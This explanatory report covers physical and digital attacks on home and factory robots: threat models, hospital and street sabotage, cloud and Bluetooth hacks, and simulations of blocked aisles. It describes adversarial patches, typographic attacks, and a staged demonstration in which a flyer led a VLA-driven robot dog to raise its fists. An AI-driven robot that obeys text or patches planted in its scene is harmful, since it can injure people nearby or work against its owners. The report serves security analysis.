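# Physical attacks on household and factory robots: which are realistic and which to test

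## How do home and factory robots perceive and act, and where can their surroundings mislead them?

A physical attack on a robot is a deliberate change to its surroundings that makes it fail without altering its software. An attacker might leave a trolley across a doorway, swap two boxes, stick a misleading label on a bottle, or rearrange a room until the robot can no longer work out where it is. The route by which an attacker affects a machine is called the attack vector, and in all these cases it is a physical object. Perturbation is a wider term for any change to the surroundings that may alter a robot's behaviour, deliberate or not. A chair in the hallway produces the same laser scan whether a child or a burglar put it there, so much of what engineers know about ordinary clutter also applies to attacks.

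In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, a survey of attacks on robots and self-driving vehicles, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that such changes bypass digital defences entirely and can keep working after a software update. This is plainly true of a blocked doorway, but less obvious for a printed pattern computed to fool one particular vision model, since a retrained model may no longer react to it.

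### Four kinds of robot

The robot vacuum is the oldest of these machines in the home. According to the manufacturer Roborock's product page *StarSight Autonomous System*, vacuums first found their way by random collisions, then with gyroscopes, and later with cameras. In 2016 the company began mass-producing models with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Roborock's *Saros 20* describes its 2026 model, which combines depth sensing with a colour camera and recognises, by the company's count, more than 300 types of obstacle. Vacuums mostly have to avoid objects, but the *Saros Z70*, reviewed in *Roborock Saros Z70 Robot Vacuum Review* (2025), also has a small folding arm that picks them up and drops them in a box.

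Household robots with full-sized arms are only now leaving the laboratory. The American company 1X is building NEO, a humanoid that is 168 centimetres tall and weighs 30 kilograms. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that the first owners' robots will do only basic chores on their own. For other chores, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee with a VR headset steers the robot. Tau Robotics already sends cleaning humanoids to homes in San Francisco, more than 50 so far according to ekriti.gr's *Ανθρωποειδή ρομπότ καθαρίζουν σπίτια με 26 ευρώ την ώρα*. A trained operator controls each of these robots remotely.

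The best figures for unaided housework come from Figure, a Californian manufacturer. In September 2026 the company published results for its control model, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes not used in training. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed, and it finished the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, reports 237 successes in 420 attempts, with partial results counted as failures. The robot therefore failed 183 times without being attacked, and any experiment has to subtract such ordinary failures before attributing any to an attack.

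The usual mobile robot in factories, warehouses and hospitals is the autonomous mobile robot (AMR), a wheeled vehicle that carries goods and plans its own route. A typical example is the MiR250, which its maker, Mobile Industrial Robots, describes in the manual as suitable for use among people without a safety enclosure. A competitor's catalogue, Omron's *MD Series*, lists two optional side lasers for detecting overhanging obstacles and an optional sensor that follows magnetic floor tape where the robot must line up exactly. Such options indicate where a basic machine is weak. For example, a laser that scans one flat plane near the floor can miss a tabletop jutting out above it.

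Production lines have by far the most robots, with about five million industrial machines worldwide in 2025, according to an International Federation of Robotics figure cited by Market Business News. Traditional industrial robots are arms that repeat a programmed movement on parts that arrive in a known place. Few factory robots are humanoids. BMW ran one humanoid model, Figure 02, at its Spartanburg plant for about 1,250 hours in 2025, and it placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts. The company is now piloting AEON, a wheeled humanoid, in battery assembly in Leipzig, according to *BMW Aktie* (2026). *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's newest robot model as the company's most capable. The model handled car parts at several Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96% success rate, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

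A robot's success rate on a production line is weak evidence of how well it copes with change. BMW prepared and supervised the workplace in Spartanburg for one operation, and Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* notes that a different part, or the same part in a different position, is enough to make a humanoid slow down or stop.

### One errand, step by step

Suppose someone tells a household robot to bring the cup from the kitchen. In the traditional, modular design, a separate program handles each step and passes its result to the next. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that run on large learned models, write the sequence as a chain of functions:

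- oₜ = P(sₜ). Perception turns the state of the surroundings at time t into observations.
- pₜ = G(u, o≤ₜ). Planning turns the instruction u and all observations so far into a plan.
- aₜ = Π(o≤ₜ, pₜ). The policy picks the next action.
- cₜ = K(aₜ, xₜ). Control converts the action into motor commands, given the robot's own posture and position xₜ.
- xₜ₊₁ = E(xₜ, cₜ). The motors carry out the commands, and the robot ends up in a new state.

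A physical attacker acts almost entirely on s, the surroundings. The functions still run as programmed, but on a misleading scene. A wet floor is a partial exception because it changes what a motor command achieves. Someone who breaks into the software changes the functions or the data that pass between them.

Robots use cameras to capture colour images, depth sensors and LiDAR to measure distances, and sensors in the joints to track where their arms are. The cameras, depth sensors and LiDAR rely on surfaces returning light in the usual way. Clean glass lets most of a laser pulse through and a mirror reflects it elsewhere, so either can make a robot detect a wall in the wrong place or miss it.

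The robot then has to work out where it is. Most mobile robots use SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), in which the software builds a map while working out the robot's position in it. Wheel sensors give a rough estimate of the distance covered, but the estimate drifts. The software corrects it by finding the position and heading at which the current scan best fits the map. In a factory, a person often supplies the finished map. The MiR250 guide on Manuals.online, for example, describes the user providing the map and choosing the goal. For its home robots, Roborock asks owners to mark their curtains in an app. The method works as long as the building still resembles its map and one stretch of wall does not look just like another.

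Next, a vision model recognizes an object in the image, such as a cup, and labels it. The robot may save the label and location in a semantic map, its stored record of which objects are where. This process assumes that the object is what it looks like and is still where the robot last recorded it. Some vision models also use readable text in a scene to identify objects, which makes them vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which a printed word overrides the object's appearance.

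A robot like the MiR250 plans its route at two levels. A global planner computes the best path to the goal around the walls on the map, and a local planner steers around obstacles that are not on the map. The errand also requires a task plan: go to the kitchen, find the cup, grasp it and come back. The global planner treats doorways that are open on the map as open in reality, but the local planner can steer the robot through only if the gap is wide enough.

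The last step is movement. The robot closes its hand around the cup as if the cup were about as heavy and slippery as it looks, and not full of hot coffee. Touch helps catch mistakes. Figure's fingertip sensors register a force as small as three grams, according to the company's *Introducing Helix 02*.

The steps run in a loop many times a second, so a robot can correct some errors as it goes, but it can also compound them. An uncorrected heading error of two degrees puts a robot about 17 centimetres out of line after five metres, which is enough to hit a door frame. Ma and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the handover between modules. Modules rarely pass on their uncertainty. For example, the vision model may score "cup" barely higher than "jar", but the planner receives only "cup", so the robot reaches for it at full speed instead of looking again.

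Industrial machines add a separate safety layer. On the MiR250, laser scanners at the front and back trigger a protective stop (an automatic halt) when a person or object is in the vehicle's path. This layer guards against collisions but does not check whether the robot is carrying the right goods to the right place.

### One learned model in place of several programs

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a single learned model that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. In Gong and colleagues' scheme, it handles both planning (G) and policy (Π), and a separate step converts its output into motor commands.

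Figure's Helix 02 controls a robot working in a kitchen. Figure calls it a single neural system, in contrast to older robots, whose engineers combined separate controllers for walking, stopping, reaching and grasping. Helix 02 still has three parts that run at different speeds. The slowest interprets the scene and instructions such as "Go back to the top rack and pick up the cups". A faster part uses the head cameras, palm cameras, touch sensors and joint positions to set targets for every joint 200 times a second. The fastest handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

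For an attacker, the main difference between VLAs and modular robots is what the robot stores. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* describes an earlier version of Helix that folds towels without any explicit representation of objects. A robot built this way has no semantic map that could hold a wrong entry, but an engineer also has no entry to inspect after it brings the wrong cup. Figure ran Helix 2.5 in 30 test homes without a map of them, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, so moving the sofa the night before could not have made a map wrong. The robot still had to find its way by what its cameras showed at the time, and one misleading view can affect the choice of object, the path of the hand, or both. It takes experiments to find out whether VLAs are easier to mislead than modular robots, because the design alone doesn't settle it.

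Many current systems are somewhere in between. According to UA.News, Gemini Robotics 2.5 pairs a reasoning model, which plans actions from the instruction and camera video, with a second model that generates the movements. If the reasoning model misinterprets the scene, the second model may accurately carry out the wrong plan.

### Who, why, and with what: the threat model

To ask whether a robot is "secure against physical attack" is too vague to answer. Security engineers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know, what they can reach and what they can change. For the errand with the cup, a simple one might read:

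- Who: a dinner guest with no technical training.
- Wants: to make the robot fail in front of its owner, as a prank.
- Knows: that it takes spoken orders and has cameras, and nothing about the model inside.
- Can reach: the hallway and kitchen, for one evening, but not the robot's body, its app or its charging station.
- Can change: the position of doors, furniture and crockery.

This guest can shut the kitchen door or put the cup in a cupboard, but cannot make an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make a vision model err when the pattern is in view. An engineer with a copy of the robot's model and a colour printer could make one.

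What the attacker knows deserves the most care, because research papers vary so much on it. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's internals and use them to calculate which change to an image will do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most try inputs and watch how the system responds. Gong and colleagues list seven visual attacks against the learned models inside robots, of which three need white-box access and two are black-box. The other two, which place readable text in the scene, are listed as needing no access to the system. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 physical attacks on vision systems, eight of them white-box. Many of those experiments used road scenes, so they are indirect evidence about kitchens. Few people in a home would have white-box access, unless the manufacturer built the robot on a model that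 anyone can download.

### Three ways for the errand to end badly

An attacker usually wants one of three outcomes. The robot may stop working, so that it stands in the hallway and never delivers the cup. It may do the wrong task, such as bringing a different cup or taking the right one to the wrong room. Or it may cause harm, for example by spilling hot coffee on a child or fetching a bottle of cleaning fluid that someone then drinks from.

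These outcomes need to be counted separately, because a defence against one can help an attacker who wants another. According to Mobile Industrial Robots' data sheet *MiR250* (2021), the robot's safety function for detecting people responds to "a human or other obstacle in the path of travel", so a cardboard box stops the vehicle just as a person does. That stop is a success for the safety engineer, but also for a saboteur who wants to delay the delivery. The usual measure, the attack success rate, is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches their goal. Researchers define the goal and the set of attempts separately for each study, so an 80% rate for stopping a robot is barely comparable with an 80% rate for making it injure someone.

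The three main kinds of physical interference enter the errand at different points:

| Physical change | Where it enters | What happens in a modular robot | Most direct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle: a closed door, a trolley in the aisle | Planning and movement | The local planner finds no gap, or the safety layer halts the robot | Stops working |
| Misleading recognition: a false label, a look-alike, a computed pattern | Recognition | A wrong object enters the plan, and every later step runs correctly on it | Wrong task, or harm if the object is dangerous |
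| Navigation disruption: rearranged furniture, a mirror, a repeated pattern of walls | Sensing and localization | The scan fits the map badly, or fits it in the wrong place | Stops working, or arrives at the wrong place |

The problems in these rows can overlap. A stack of crates in a warehouse aisle blocks an AMR's path and may also hide the wall it needs to work out its position. A robot that has mistaken one room for another may recognise and grasp a cup correctly but still bring back the wrong one. A tester who records only that the wrong cup arrived would probably blame the vision model.

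## Who could interfere with a robot, how would they do it, and what has happened so far?

To change a robot's surroundings, an attacker has to come near the robot or send an object that will. Fairly few people can do this in a home or a factory, and most of them have permission to be there, so a locked door does little to stop them. They differ in what they might want, how long they spend near the robot and how much they learn about it.

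| Person | Possible motive | Time near the robot | Likely knowledge | How a change gets in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | A quarrel at home, dislike of the robot | Every day | Its routines, commands and usual mistakes | Moved: doors, furniture, crockery |
| Child | Play, curiosity | Every day | What makes it stop or turn, learned by trial | Moved or brought: toys, drawings, stickers |
| Guest | A prank | A few hours | What any onlooker can see | Moved, or brought in a bag |
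| Tradesperson or cleaner | Theft, a dispute over pay | Hours, often alone, sometimes every week | The layout of the home, perhaps the robot's model | Moved during the work, or brought with the tools |
| Sender of a parcel | Harassment, advertising | None | The address | Delivered, or left on the packaging |
| Factory employee | Fear for a job, a grievance | Whole shifts | Routes, timetables and stopping behaviour | Moved: pallets, trolleys, the robot itself |
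| Contractor | A grievance, payment from a competitor | Days or weeks | Technical details of machines they service | Brought with the equipment |
| Factory visitor | Protest, spying | An hour or two, usually with an escort | Little beyond public information | Brought |
| Supplier | A commercial dispute, hiding a short delivery | None | Where the goods go and which labels matter | Left on packaging |

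Only the employee's motive has good evidence behind it, mostly from hospitals. The others are plausible guesses.

Time near the robot can make up for a lack of technical knowledge. A child who lives with a robot can try something new every afternoon and see whether it stops, turns or signals for help. This is black-box access, which researchers assume in many papers, and it requires no computer. A visitor on a factory tour has to guess right the first time or copy a published trick.

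White-box access is much rarer. Contractors who install or service robots are the most likely to have it, but even they may be able to change a controller's settings without seeing the learned model.

1X and Tau Robotics have staff who remotely steer robots inside customers' homes, so a stranger may see the rooms regularly. But the operator can move things there only with the robot's hands, and a dishonest one would be abusing the control software rather than tampering with the robot's surroundings.

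### Moved, brought, delivered or printed on the box

An attacker leaves the least evidence by moving something already in the room. There is no foreign object to find, and if a trolley is left in a doorway, anyone in the building might have put it there, perhaps without thinking about the robot.

Attackers have more choice when they bring in an object, because they can prepare it elsewhere, and it need not look suspicious. At the CyberSec 2026 conference in Taiwan, researchers from the security company VicOne showed a robot dog running a VLA that made a heart sign when it saw a picture of a smiling woman. One of them then placed a conference flyer that included large bold words about combat in front of the picture, and the dog raised its fists instead, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*. Visitors to trade fairs commonly carry flyers, so the route is realistic.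 The demonstration doesn't show how often such a flyer would work elsewhere, because VicOne's researchers controlled the robot, the flyer and the scene.

An attacker who has an object delivered is not there when it arrives. The resident decides where to put it, and it may never come into the robot's view. The attacker therefore needs an object that works from many angles and in many kinds of light, or must accept that the attack will often fail.

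Packaging matters more in warehouses, where machines routinely read labels. A supplier prints the same box thousands of times, so one misleading design could reach every customer's robots, while the other three routes normally affect one building at a time. But a supplier would be easy to trace, because the company's name is on the delivery note.

### Sabotage in hospitals

The most detailed account of robot sabotage at work comes from Matt Beane, who observed semi-autonomous delivery robots at three hospitals around 2013, when he was a doctoral student at MIT. The hospitals did not replace people in similar delivery jobs who quit. Managers at all three soon noticed that some entry-level workers were sabotaging the robots (*Robo-Sabotage Is Surprisingly Common*, MIT Technology Review, 2015).

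Some workers kicked and punched the robots, hit them with a baseball bat or stabbed their "faces" with pens. Much of the sabotage was less violent. Workers hid robots in the basement, moved them off their planned routes, covered their sensors, walked slowly in front of them and, most of all, used them as little as possible.

The quiet methods are more relevant to homes and factories than the baseball bat. A bat leaves a dent, and the hospital can look for the person who swung it. Someone who walks slowly down a corridor can delay a robot because it moves cautiously around people, and a manager would struggle to prove that the delay was deliberate. None of the quiet methods requires knowledge of software, and all are meant to make the robot work less or stop working. Beane mentions no one who tried to make a robot deliver the wrong medicine or run into a patient.

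Beane's account is good evidence of what workers do, but it gives no count of incidents, saboteurs or late deliveries, so it is hard to judge how often they do it. Some staff at the same hospitals named and dressed the robots, and one employee baked a robot zucchini bread for Thanksgiving.

Researchers at De Montfort University in Leicester later heard similar accounts about British health care. Jonathan Payne, a professor there, spoke of "workers standing in the way of robots" and of minor acts of sabotage, according to Webber (2019), in *Staff ‘sabotaging’ robot co-workers, study finds*. Payne was repeating what workers had told the researchers, which is weaker evidence than direct observation. Still, people in another country described the same behaviour several years later, so Beane's hospitals were probably not an isolated case.

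Webber contrasts Britain with Norway, where staff gave their robots affectionate names. Payne advised British employers to explain to staff why they were bringing in the machines. If that works, it is an inexpensive defence against sabotage by the workers who best know how a factory robot behaves, but neither Payne nor Beane measured whether sabotage fell afterwards.

Hospitals and factories use the same kinds of AMR, among employees who may fear for their jobs. But factories can fence off robots and supervise the floor more closely than hospitals can supervise their corridors, so the hospital findings may not fully apply to factories.

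### Robots on the pavement

More incidents have involved delivery robots on public pavements, and there is at least one usable figure for them. Around 2020, Felipe Chavez, chief executive of the start-up Kiwibot, said that about 1,600 (2%) of its first 80,000 deliveries on the Berkeley campus of the University of California had involved vandalism. Wilkins repeats the figure in *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism*, an account of newer cases from Sheffield, Leeds, Los Angeles and Philadelphia, but does not report what Kiwibot counted as an incident. If the company included every kick and shove, most of the 1,600 may not have involved misleading a robot through its surroundings.

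Philadelphia's delivery robots arrived in March 2026. Early that month, a pedestrian sat on one while it was making a delivery, and someone else scrawled "DESTROY ME PLZ" on it. About two weeks later, someone kicked over another robot around midnight, in view of the security cameras on a passing karaoke trolley. Police were not investigating either incident, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026), but they said anyone who damages a robot could be charged with criminal mischief.

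By May, people in the city had also blocked robots, run them over and covered them in graffiti. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly is suddenly teeming with robots. Is resistance futile?* describes schoolchildren who stopped one by standing around it until a passer-by shooed them away. They needed no tools and damaged nothing. Beane's hospital workers had slowed their robots in much the same way. Avride, which makes the robots, told the newspaper that the level of vandalism in Philadelphia had not been exceptional compared with other cities.

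Pavement robots are only partly comparable to robots in homes and factories. A pavement robot meets thousands of strangers, some of them drunk, with no owner nearby. If Kiwibot's 2% held indoors, a household robot that ran a dozen errands a day would be attacked about every four days, which is implausible for most families. Homes and factories have fewer possible attackers, and the owner knows most of them. But they have more time to learn which attacks work, and they may have a personal motive.

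The public record also leaves out many cases. The Philadelphia kick became news because a camera caught it. Minor incidents, such as a slow walker delaying a robot by half a minute or a child shutting a robot vacuum in a cupboard, don't make the news. A factory manager can warn or dismiss an employee without telling anyone outside the company. So even if there were few public reports from factories and homes, that would be weak evidence that sabotage is rare there.

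*Robot Vandalism*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that some people damage robots as a political act, to take part in a wider conflict. It applies sociological theories of vandalism to three cases: the burning of Waymo's driverless cars in Los Angeles in 2025, an attack on a Knightscope security robot in San Francisco in 2017, and the destruction of the hitchhiking robot hitchBOT in Philadelphia in 2015. The graffiti on two delivery robots in Sheffield, which read "off our streets", fits this explanation well. A political attacker probably wants people to notice, so visible damage suits them better than secretly making a robot bring the wrong box. An employee who has a grievance but wants to keep their job would prefer sabotage that is hard to notice.

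No report of these incidents mentions anyone trying to fool a robot's vision model with a printed pattern or label. The only printed attack among the cases here, VicOne's flyer, was a staged demonstration that used readable words rather than a computed adversarial patch. But malicious patches could easily go unrecognised. If one made a warehouse robot pick up the wrong box, the operator would see what looked like an ordinary picking error and might never check the shelf for a patch.

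### Why not break into the software?

In 2024 hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums over the network and used them to chase pets and yell racist slurs. The Verge mentions these attacks in its first-hand report on a newer flaw in the DJI Romo vacuum. Digitpatrox reposted that report as *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*.

The DJI flaw came to light in February 2026. Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, had wanted to steer his new vacuum with a game controller. Using an AI coding assistant, he worked out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and extracted the token that identified him as its owner. The servers then gave him access to about 7,000 vacuums. Azdoufal said he could drive them, watch and listen through them, and see the floor plans of their owners' homes. He had tested the remote control and live video with a friend.

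In a demonstration for a reporter from The Verge, Azdoufal's laptop catalogued 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries within nine minutes. By then DJI had blocked access to the driving controls and cameras, but not to the maps. The serial number of a colleague's vacuum was enough for the reporter to see an accurate plan of the colleague's home appear on a laptop in another country.

DJI fixed the flaw with two updates, on February 8 and 10, and owners did not have to do anything. The company said it had found the flaw itself in late January, but Azdoufal doubts this. It also said that nearly all the access it could identify came from researchers testing their own devices, with "a handful of potential exceptions". DJI later paid Azdoufal a $30,000 reward, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*, but did not make clear which discovery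 it was for.

A researcher known as tokay0 found a similar weakness in Shark's vacuums. Someone with a digital certificate taken from one vacuum could send commands to others in the same cloud region. The researcher tried this only on two purchased machines, but saw replies suggesting that devices with about 674,000 serial numbers had the command feature. SharkNinja fixed its cloud service in July 2026, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

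The Unitree G1 case is closer to a physical attack because the attacker had to be near the robot. The G1 is a humanoid that costs about $20,000 and weighs about 40 kilograms. Security researcher Olivier Laflamme spent about three months studying it and gained full control of the computer that moves it, starting from Bluetooth range and without touching the robot. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's list of possible consequences, including spying through the cameras, tampering with the robot's perception and turning off its collision detection.

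Laflamme also showed that one compromised G1 could attack the next one in range. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that he tried this on two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far it would spread in a warehouse. One step relied on Unitree's cloud service, which gave any logged-in customer a robot's secret key without checking who owned the robot. In July 2026, before Laflamme published his findings on August 27, Unitree added an ownership check that blocked the attack as he had demonstrated it.

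The faults inside the robot needed a separate repair. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry by the Spanish cybersecurity agency INCIBE, rates the Bluetooth flaw as high severity and lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Laflamme says Unitree released a newer version on September 1 that reportedly blocks the attack, but he has not checked it himself. A year earlier, other researchers had disclosed a Bluetooth flaw in the G1 and three other Unitree models that could also let an attack spread from robot to robot, according to IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*.

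Factory robots also have security flaws, but an attacker usually has to get onto the factory's network first. In 2026, Vera Mens of the security company Claroty found a flaw in the software of Universal Robots' arms, which work alongside people. It scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and let an attacker run commands on the robot without a password. The attack works only if a certain service is switched on and the attacker can connect to it, and company firewalls normally block such connections from the internet. The American cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw, according to TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot*. The manufacturer has released a corrected version, but each factory has to install it.

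Contractors and suppliers are another possible source of interference, because they often bring the laptops and storage devices that connect to factory machines. In a 2026 survey, the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asked how attackers first get into industrial networks. The share of respondents naming the supply chain rose from 21% to 30% in a year, and the share naming compromised USB drives, engineering laptops and similar equipment rose from 15% to 24%, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). The survey covers industrial systems in general, so robots may differ, but an authorized technician servicing a robot could put its software at risk as well as its surroundings.

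### What the robot-flaw database counts

On December 2, 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database of known flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the group's first analysis found that attackers could exploit 897 of the 1,134 assessed flaws (79%) over a network or from nearby. Only eight required touching the hardware.

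These figures don't show that physical attacks are unimportant, because the database collects flaws in products. Nobody files a report because a door was shut or a colleague walked slowly, so nothing Beane's hospital workers did would add to the eight. The figures compare ways of reaching a product's flaws and don't measure how often people interfere with its surroundings. Most of the records are also not specific to robots (only 255 are).

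VicOne, the security company that staged the flyer demonstration, helped build the database. On CTFtime, a website that lists hacking competitions, the researchers behind VicOne's laboratory appear as organisers of the community's Robotic Hacking Village, and VicOne ran a robot safety contest with the community at DEF CON in August 2026. VicOne sells robot security, so it benefits when manufacturers worry about it. That is a reason for caution about the group's estimate that 81 of the 255 robot flaws could have serious effects on physical safety, which rests on its own judgement, but not a reason to distrust its count of published flaws.

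The group could confirm a fix for only 127 of the 255 robot flaws (50%), compared with 90% for AI software. This is the most useful figure for understanding an attacker's choice, although some of the other robot flaws may also have fixes. DJI's quick repair may therefore not have been typical.

### Which route would an attacker choose?

| | Changing the surroundings | Breaking into the software |
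|---|---|---|
| Scale | Usually one robot or one building; more if the change is on packaging | About 7,000 DJI vacuums from one laptop; two robots in Laflamme's test |
| Skill | None to block a path; expert knowledge to compute a patch | Three months' work for Laflamme; an AI coding assistant and a hobby project for Azdoufal |
| Traceability | Few suspects, but the change may pass for clutter | Server records may identify an account, but its user may be abroad |
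| Repair | Someone removes the object, but can put it back the next day | One cloud update can protect every robot; other fixes need installing on each machine |

A skilled stranger who wants to reach many robots would do better to attack their software. This may also allow more serious harm. Laflamme lists turning off collision detection as a possibility on the G1, whereas a person who rearranges the furniture still has to get past whatever safety functions the robot has.

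Attacking a robot also takes less skill than it used to. Azdoufal is not a security professional, and AI models can now find many flaws by themselves. In December 2026, Anthropic's security researchers showed that its Claude models, given a program's code and no hints, found 11 of 21 previously discovered bugs, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Manufacturers can use the same tools to find and repair flaws before attackers find them, but this protects only the robots that receive the repairs.

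For most people with access to a robot, however, physical interference is easier than hacking. A hospital porter who resents a delivery robot has no reason to spend three months on its Bluetooth connection when he can walk slowly in front of it, and a child has even less reason. Better passwords would not stop these attackers, and weaker software security would not make them switch to hacking, because they already have a method that takes little effort and is hard to tell from an accident.

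A contractor or a competitor with money could choose between hacking a robot and physically interfering with it. They might prefer physical interference where the robot has no network connection, where its software is up to date, or where hacking would set off an investigation but a misplaced pallet would not. An outsider might not have to enter the building. One in five respondents to the SANS survey had encountered social engineering with deepfakes aimed at plant staff, and plants often approve changes by phone or radio once someone recognises the caller's voice. A caller who can imitate a supervisor could ask staff for a password or ask them to put a pallet in the wrong aisle.

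An attacker can also combine the routes. A burglar with access to the floor plans on DJI's servers would have learned which rooms a vacuum visits and how they connect, which otherwise only residents and their cleaners would know. Assuming in a threat model that a stranger knows nothing about the home is therefore safe only as long as the manufacturer keeps its maps private.

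## What can someone achieve just by placing or moving objects?

Anyone can move an object, and the effect on a robot depends largely on whether the robot notices and understands the change. An autonomous mobile robot normally detects a trolley across a doorway and stops, so the trolley mostly causes a delay. The same robot may not detect a clean pane of glass. A household robot told to clear a desk may clearly see a heavy vase on top of a book and still pull the book away. With the glass and the vase, the robot carries on, so something can break or someone can get hurt.

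### A blocked path

If someone leaves a trolley in an aisle, an approaching AMR slows down while its local planner searches for a gap, and its global planner then searches for another route. If the robot finds no way through or around, it waits and eventually signals for help. It is slow or stationary for most of this time and can still make a protective stop, so the result is usually lost work rather than injury. The delay itself can cause harm, though, for example when a hospital robot is carrying urgent medicine.

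How much work a factory loses when someone blocks a vehicle's path depends on the type of vehicle. *Simulation based method to compare AGV and AMR systems*, a master's thesis by Suarez Evangelio at the Polytechnic University of Turin, simulated a factory that assembles electric bicycles. The factory used either AMRs or automated guided vehicles (AGVs), an older type that follows fixed paths. Occasionally a worker stepped into the path near a loading point and stood there for 20 seconds. The AMRs drove around the worker, and their output barely changed. The AGVs had to wait, and in the worst scenarios they delivered nothing in an eight-hour shift.

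That zero is better read as a worst case than as a forecast. A worker appeared about every 10 minutes at the busiest point and every 20 or 35 minutes at most others. In total, someone was in the way somewhere for roughly a tenth of the shift, or a fifth in the runs with twice as many interruptions. Waiting alone can't use up a whole shift. Suarez Evangelio attributes the result to deadlock, in which the vehicles stay stuck, but in a real factory someone would come and free them.

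Blockages do more damage where robots share narrow aisles. In *Late Autumn* (2026), AI agents rewrote the traffic planner of a simulated warehouse to increase its output. Of the 691 cells that robots could enter, 470 lay in corridors one robot wide, where a robot that stopped to load or unload held up every robot behind it. In three attempts, agents independently found this bottleneck and gave robots leaving a corridor priority over robots entering it. They also made the planner penalize trips to shelves behind an occupied stretch of corridor. These two rules produced between 28% and 67% of the improvement in those attempts. A pallet in such a corridor would block robots in the same way, but would stay there until someone moved it.

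Delays also spread to robots whose own paths are clear. *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (Cao, 2026) explains how fleet software prevents collisions by setting the order in which robots move. For example, a forklift may have to wait until a particular vehicle has passed through a crossing. If someone stands in front of that vehicle, the forklift keeps waiting, and so do the robots behind it. Cao's software can change the order while the robots are running, so that the forklift goes first. The coordination system as a whole increased throughput by more than 30%, but that figure does not measure recovery from a blocked aisle.

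Slowing traffic in an aisle can reduce a warehouse's throughput even if the aisle isn't completely blocked. *Analysing the Effects of Congestion on Hybrid Order Picking Systems*, by Street, Jujjavarapu and colleagues, simulated a warehouse where six people picked goods from the shelves and AGVs carried them away. Ten AGVs raised throughput by 105% if vehicles and people never slowed one another down in the aisles. As the assumed slowing from each extra person or vehicle in an aisle increased, the gain shrank to 68%, 32% and then 3%, and under the strongest assumption throughput was lower than with no AGVs. The hospital workers who walked slowly in front of delivery robots were relying on much the same effect.

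The most disruptive response to an obstacle is to stop every robot. According to Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen (2026), in *No Need to Stop the Fleet*, something as minor as a fallen object can stop the whole fleet. They simulated 15 robots on a square grid. The fleet finished about 50 jobs when every robot stopped, and about 210 when the software closed off only the affected spot. But the full stop began about a quarter of the way through the simulation and lasted until the end. In a real warehouse, the loss would depend on how soon someone picked up the object.

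The fleet lost one or two robots when the spot was closed off, because they drove into the closed area and stayed there. Ogorelysheva and colleagues also designed a detour around the spot and proved that robots taking it can't collide. But the proof holds only if the robots always keep far apart, even when nothing is in the way, and a fleet spaced this way finished at most 74 jobs. A warehouse where objects rarely fall would lose more output to this spacing than to the stops.

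A robot could also push the obstacle aside. *Conflict-Based Search and Prioritized Planning for Multi-Agent Path Finding Among Movable Obstacles* (Hu, Zhao and Ren, 2025) presents what it calls a first attempt to plan for several such robots, with up to 20 robots and hundreds of objects. The number of possible layouts grows exponentially with the number of robots and movable objects, so planning soon becomes very hard. The robot would also have to know that the obstacle is safe to push.

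All these figures for lost output come from simulations, none of which included an attacker. Ogorelysheva and colleagues, for instance, chose the place and time of the obstacle at random. An employee who knows the routes and timetables could choose the narrowest aisle at the busiest hour, so a deliberate blockage can probably cause a larger loss than the simulated average. At home there is usually only one robot and no queue behind it, so a closed door just keeps it from cleaning one room or delivering a cup.

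### Obstacles that the sensors miss

A planner can avoid only the obstacles that the sensors detect. Glass and mirrors are not the only things that they can miss.

| Obstacle | Why a sensor can miss it | What may still detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean glass | Light passes through or bounces away from the sensor | Ultrasound, touch |
| Mirror | Light travels on to another surface, so the robot records open space behind the mirror | Ultrasound, touch |
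| Black object | The surface absorbs most of the light, and the echo is too weak | Ultrasound, or a colour camera if the background is lighter |
| Thin object, such as a cable | It fits between two laser beams or covers only a few pixels | Further scans as the robot moves, touch |
| Low object | It lies below the plane that the laser scans | A depth camera that points at the floor |
| Overhanging object | It sticks out above that plane | A depth camera or a second laser that covers the robot's full height |

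Two laser beams diverging by half a degree are more than four centimetres apart at five metres, which is enough for a thin table leg to stand between them. The gap narrows as the robot gets closer, so the robot usually detects the leg in time, but clean glass can stay invisible to it right up to the collision.

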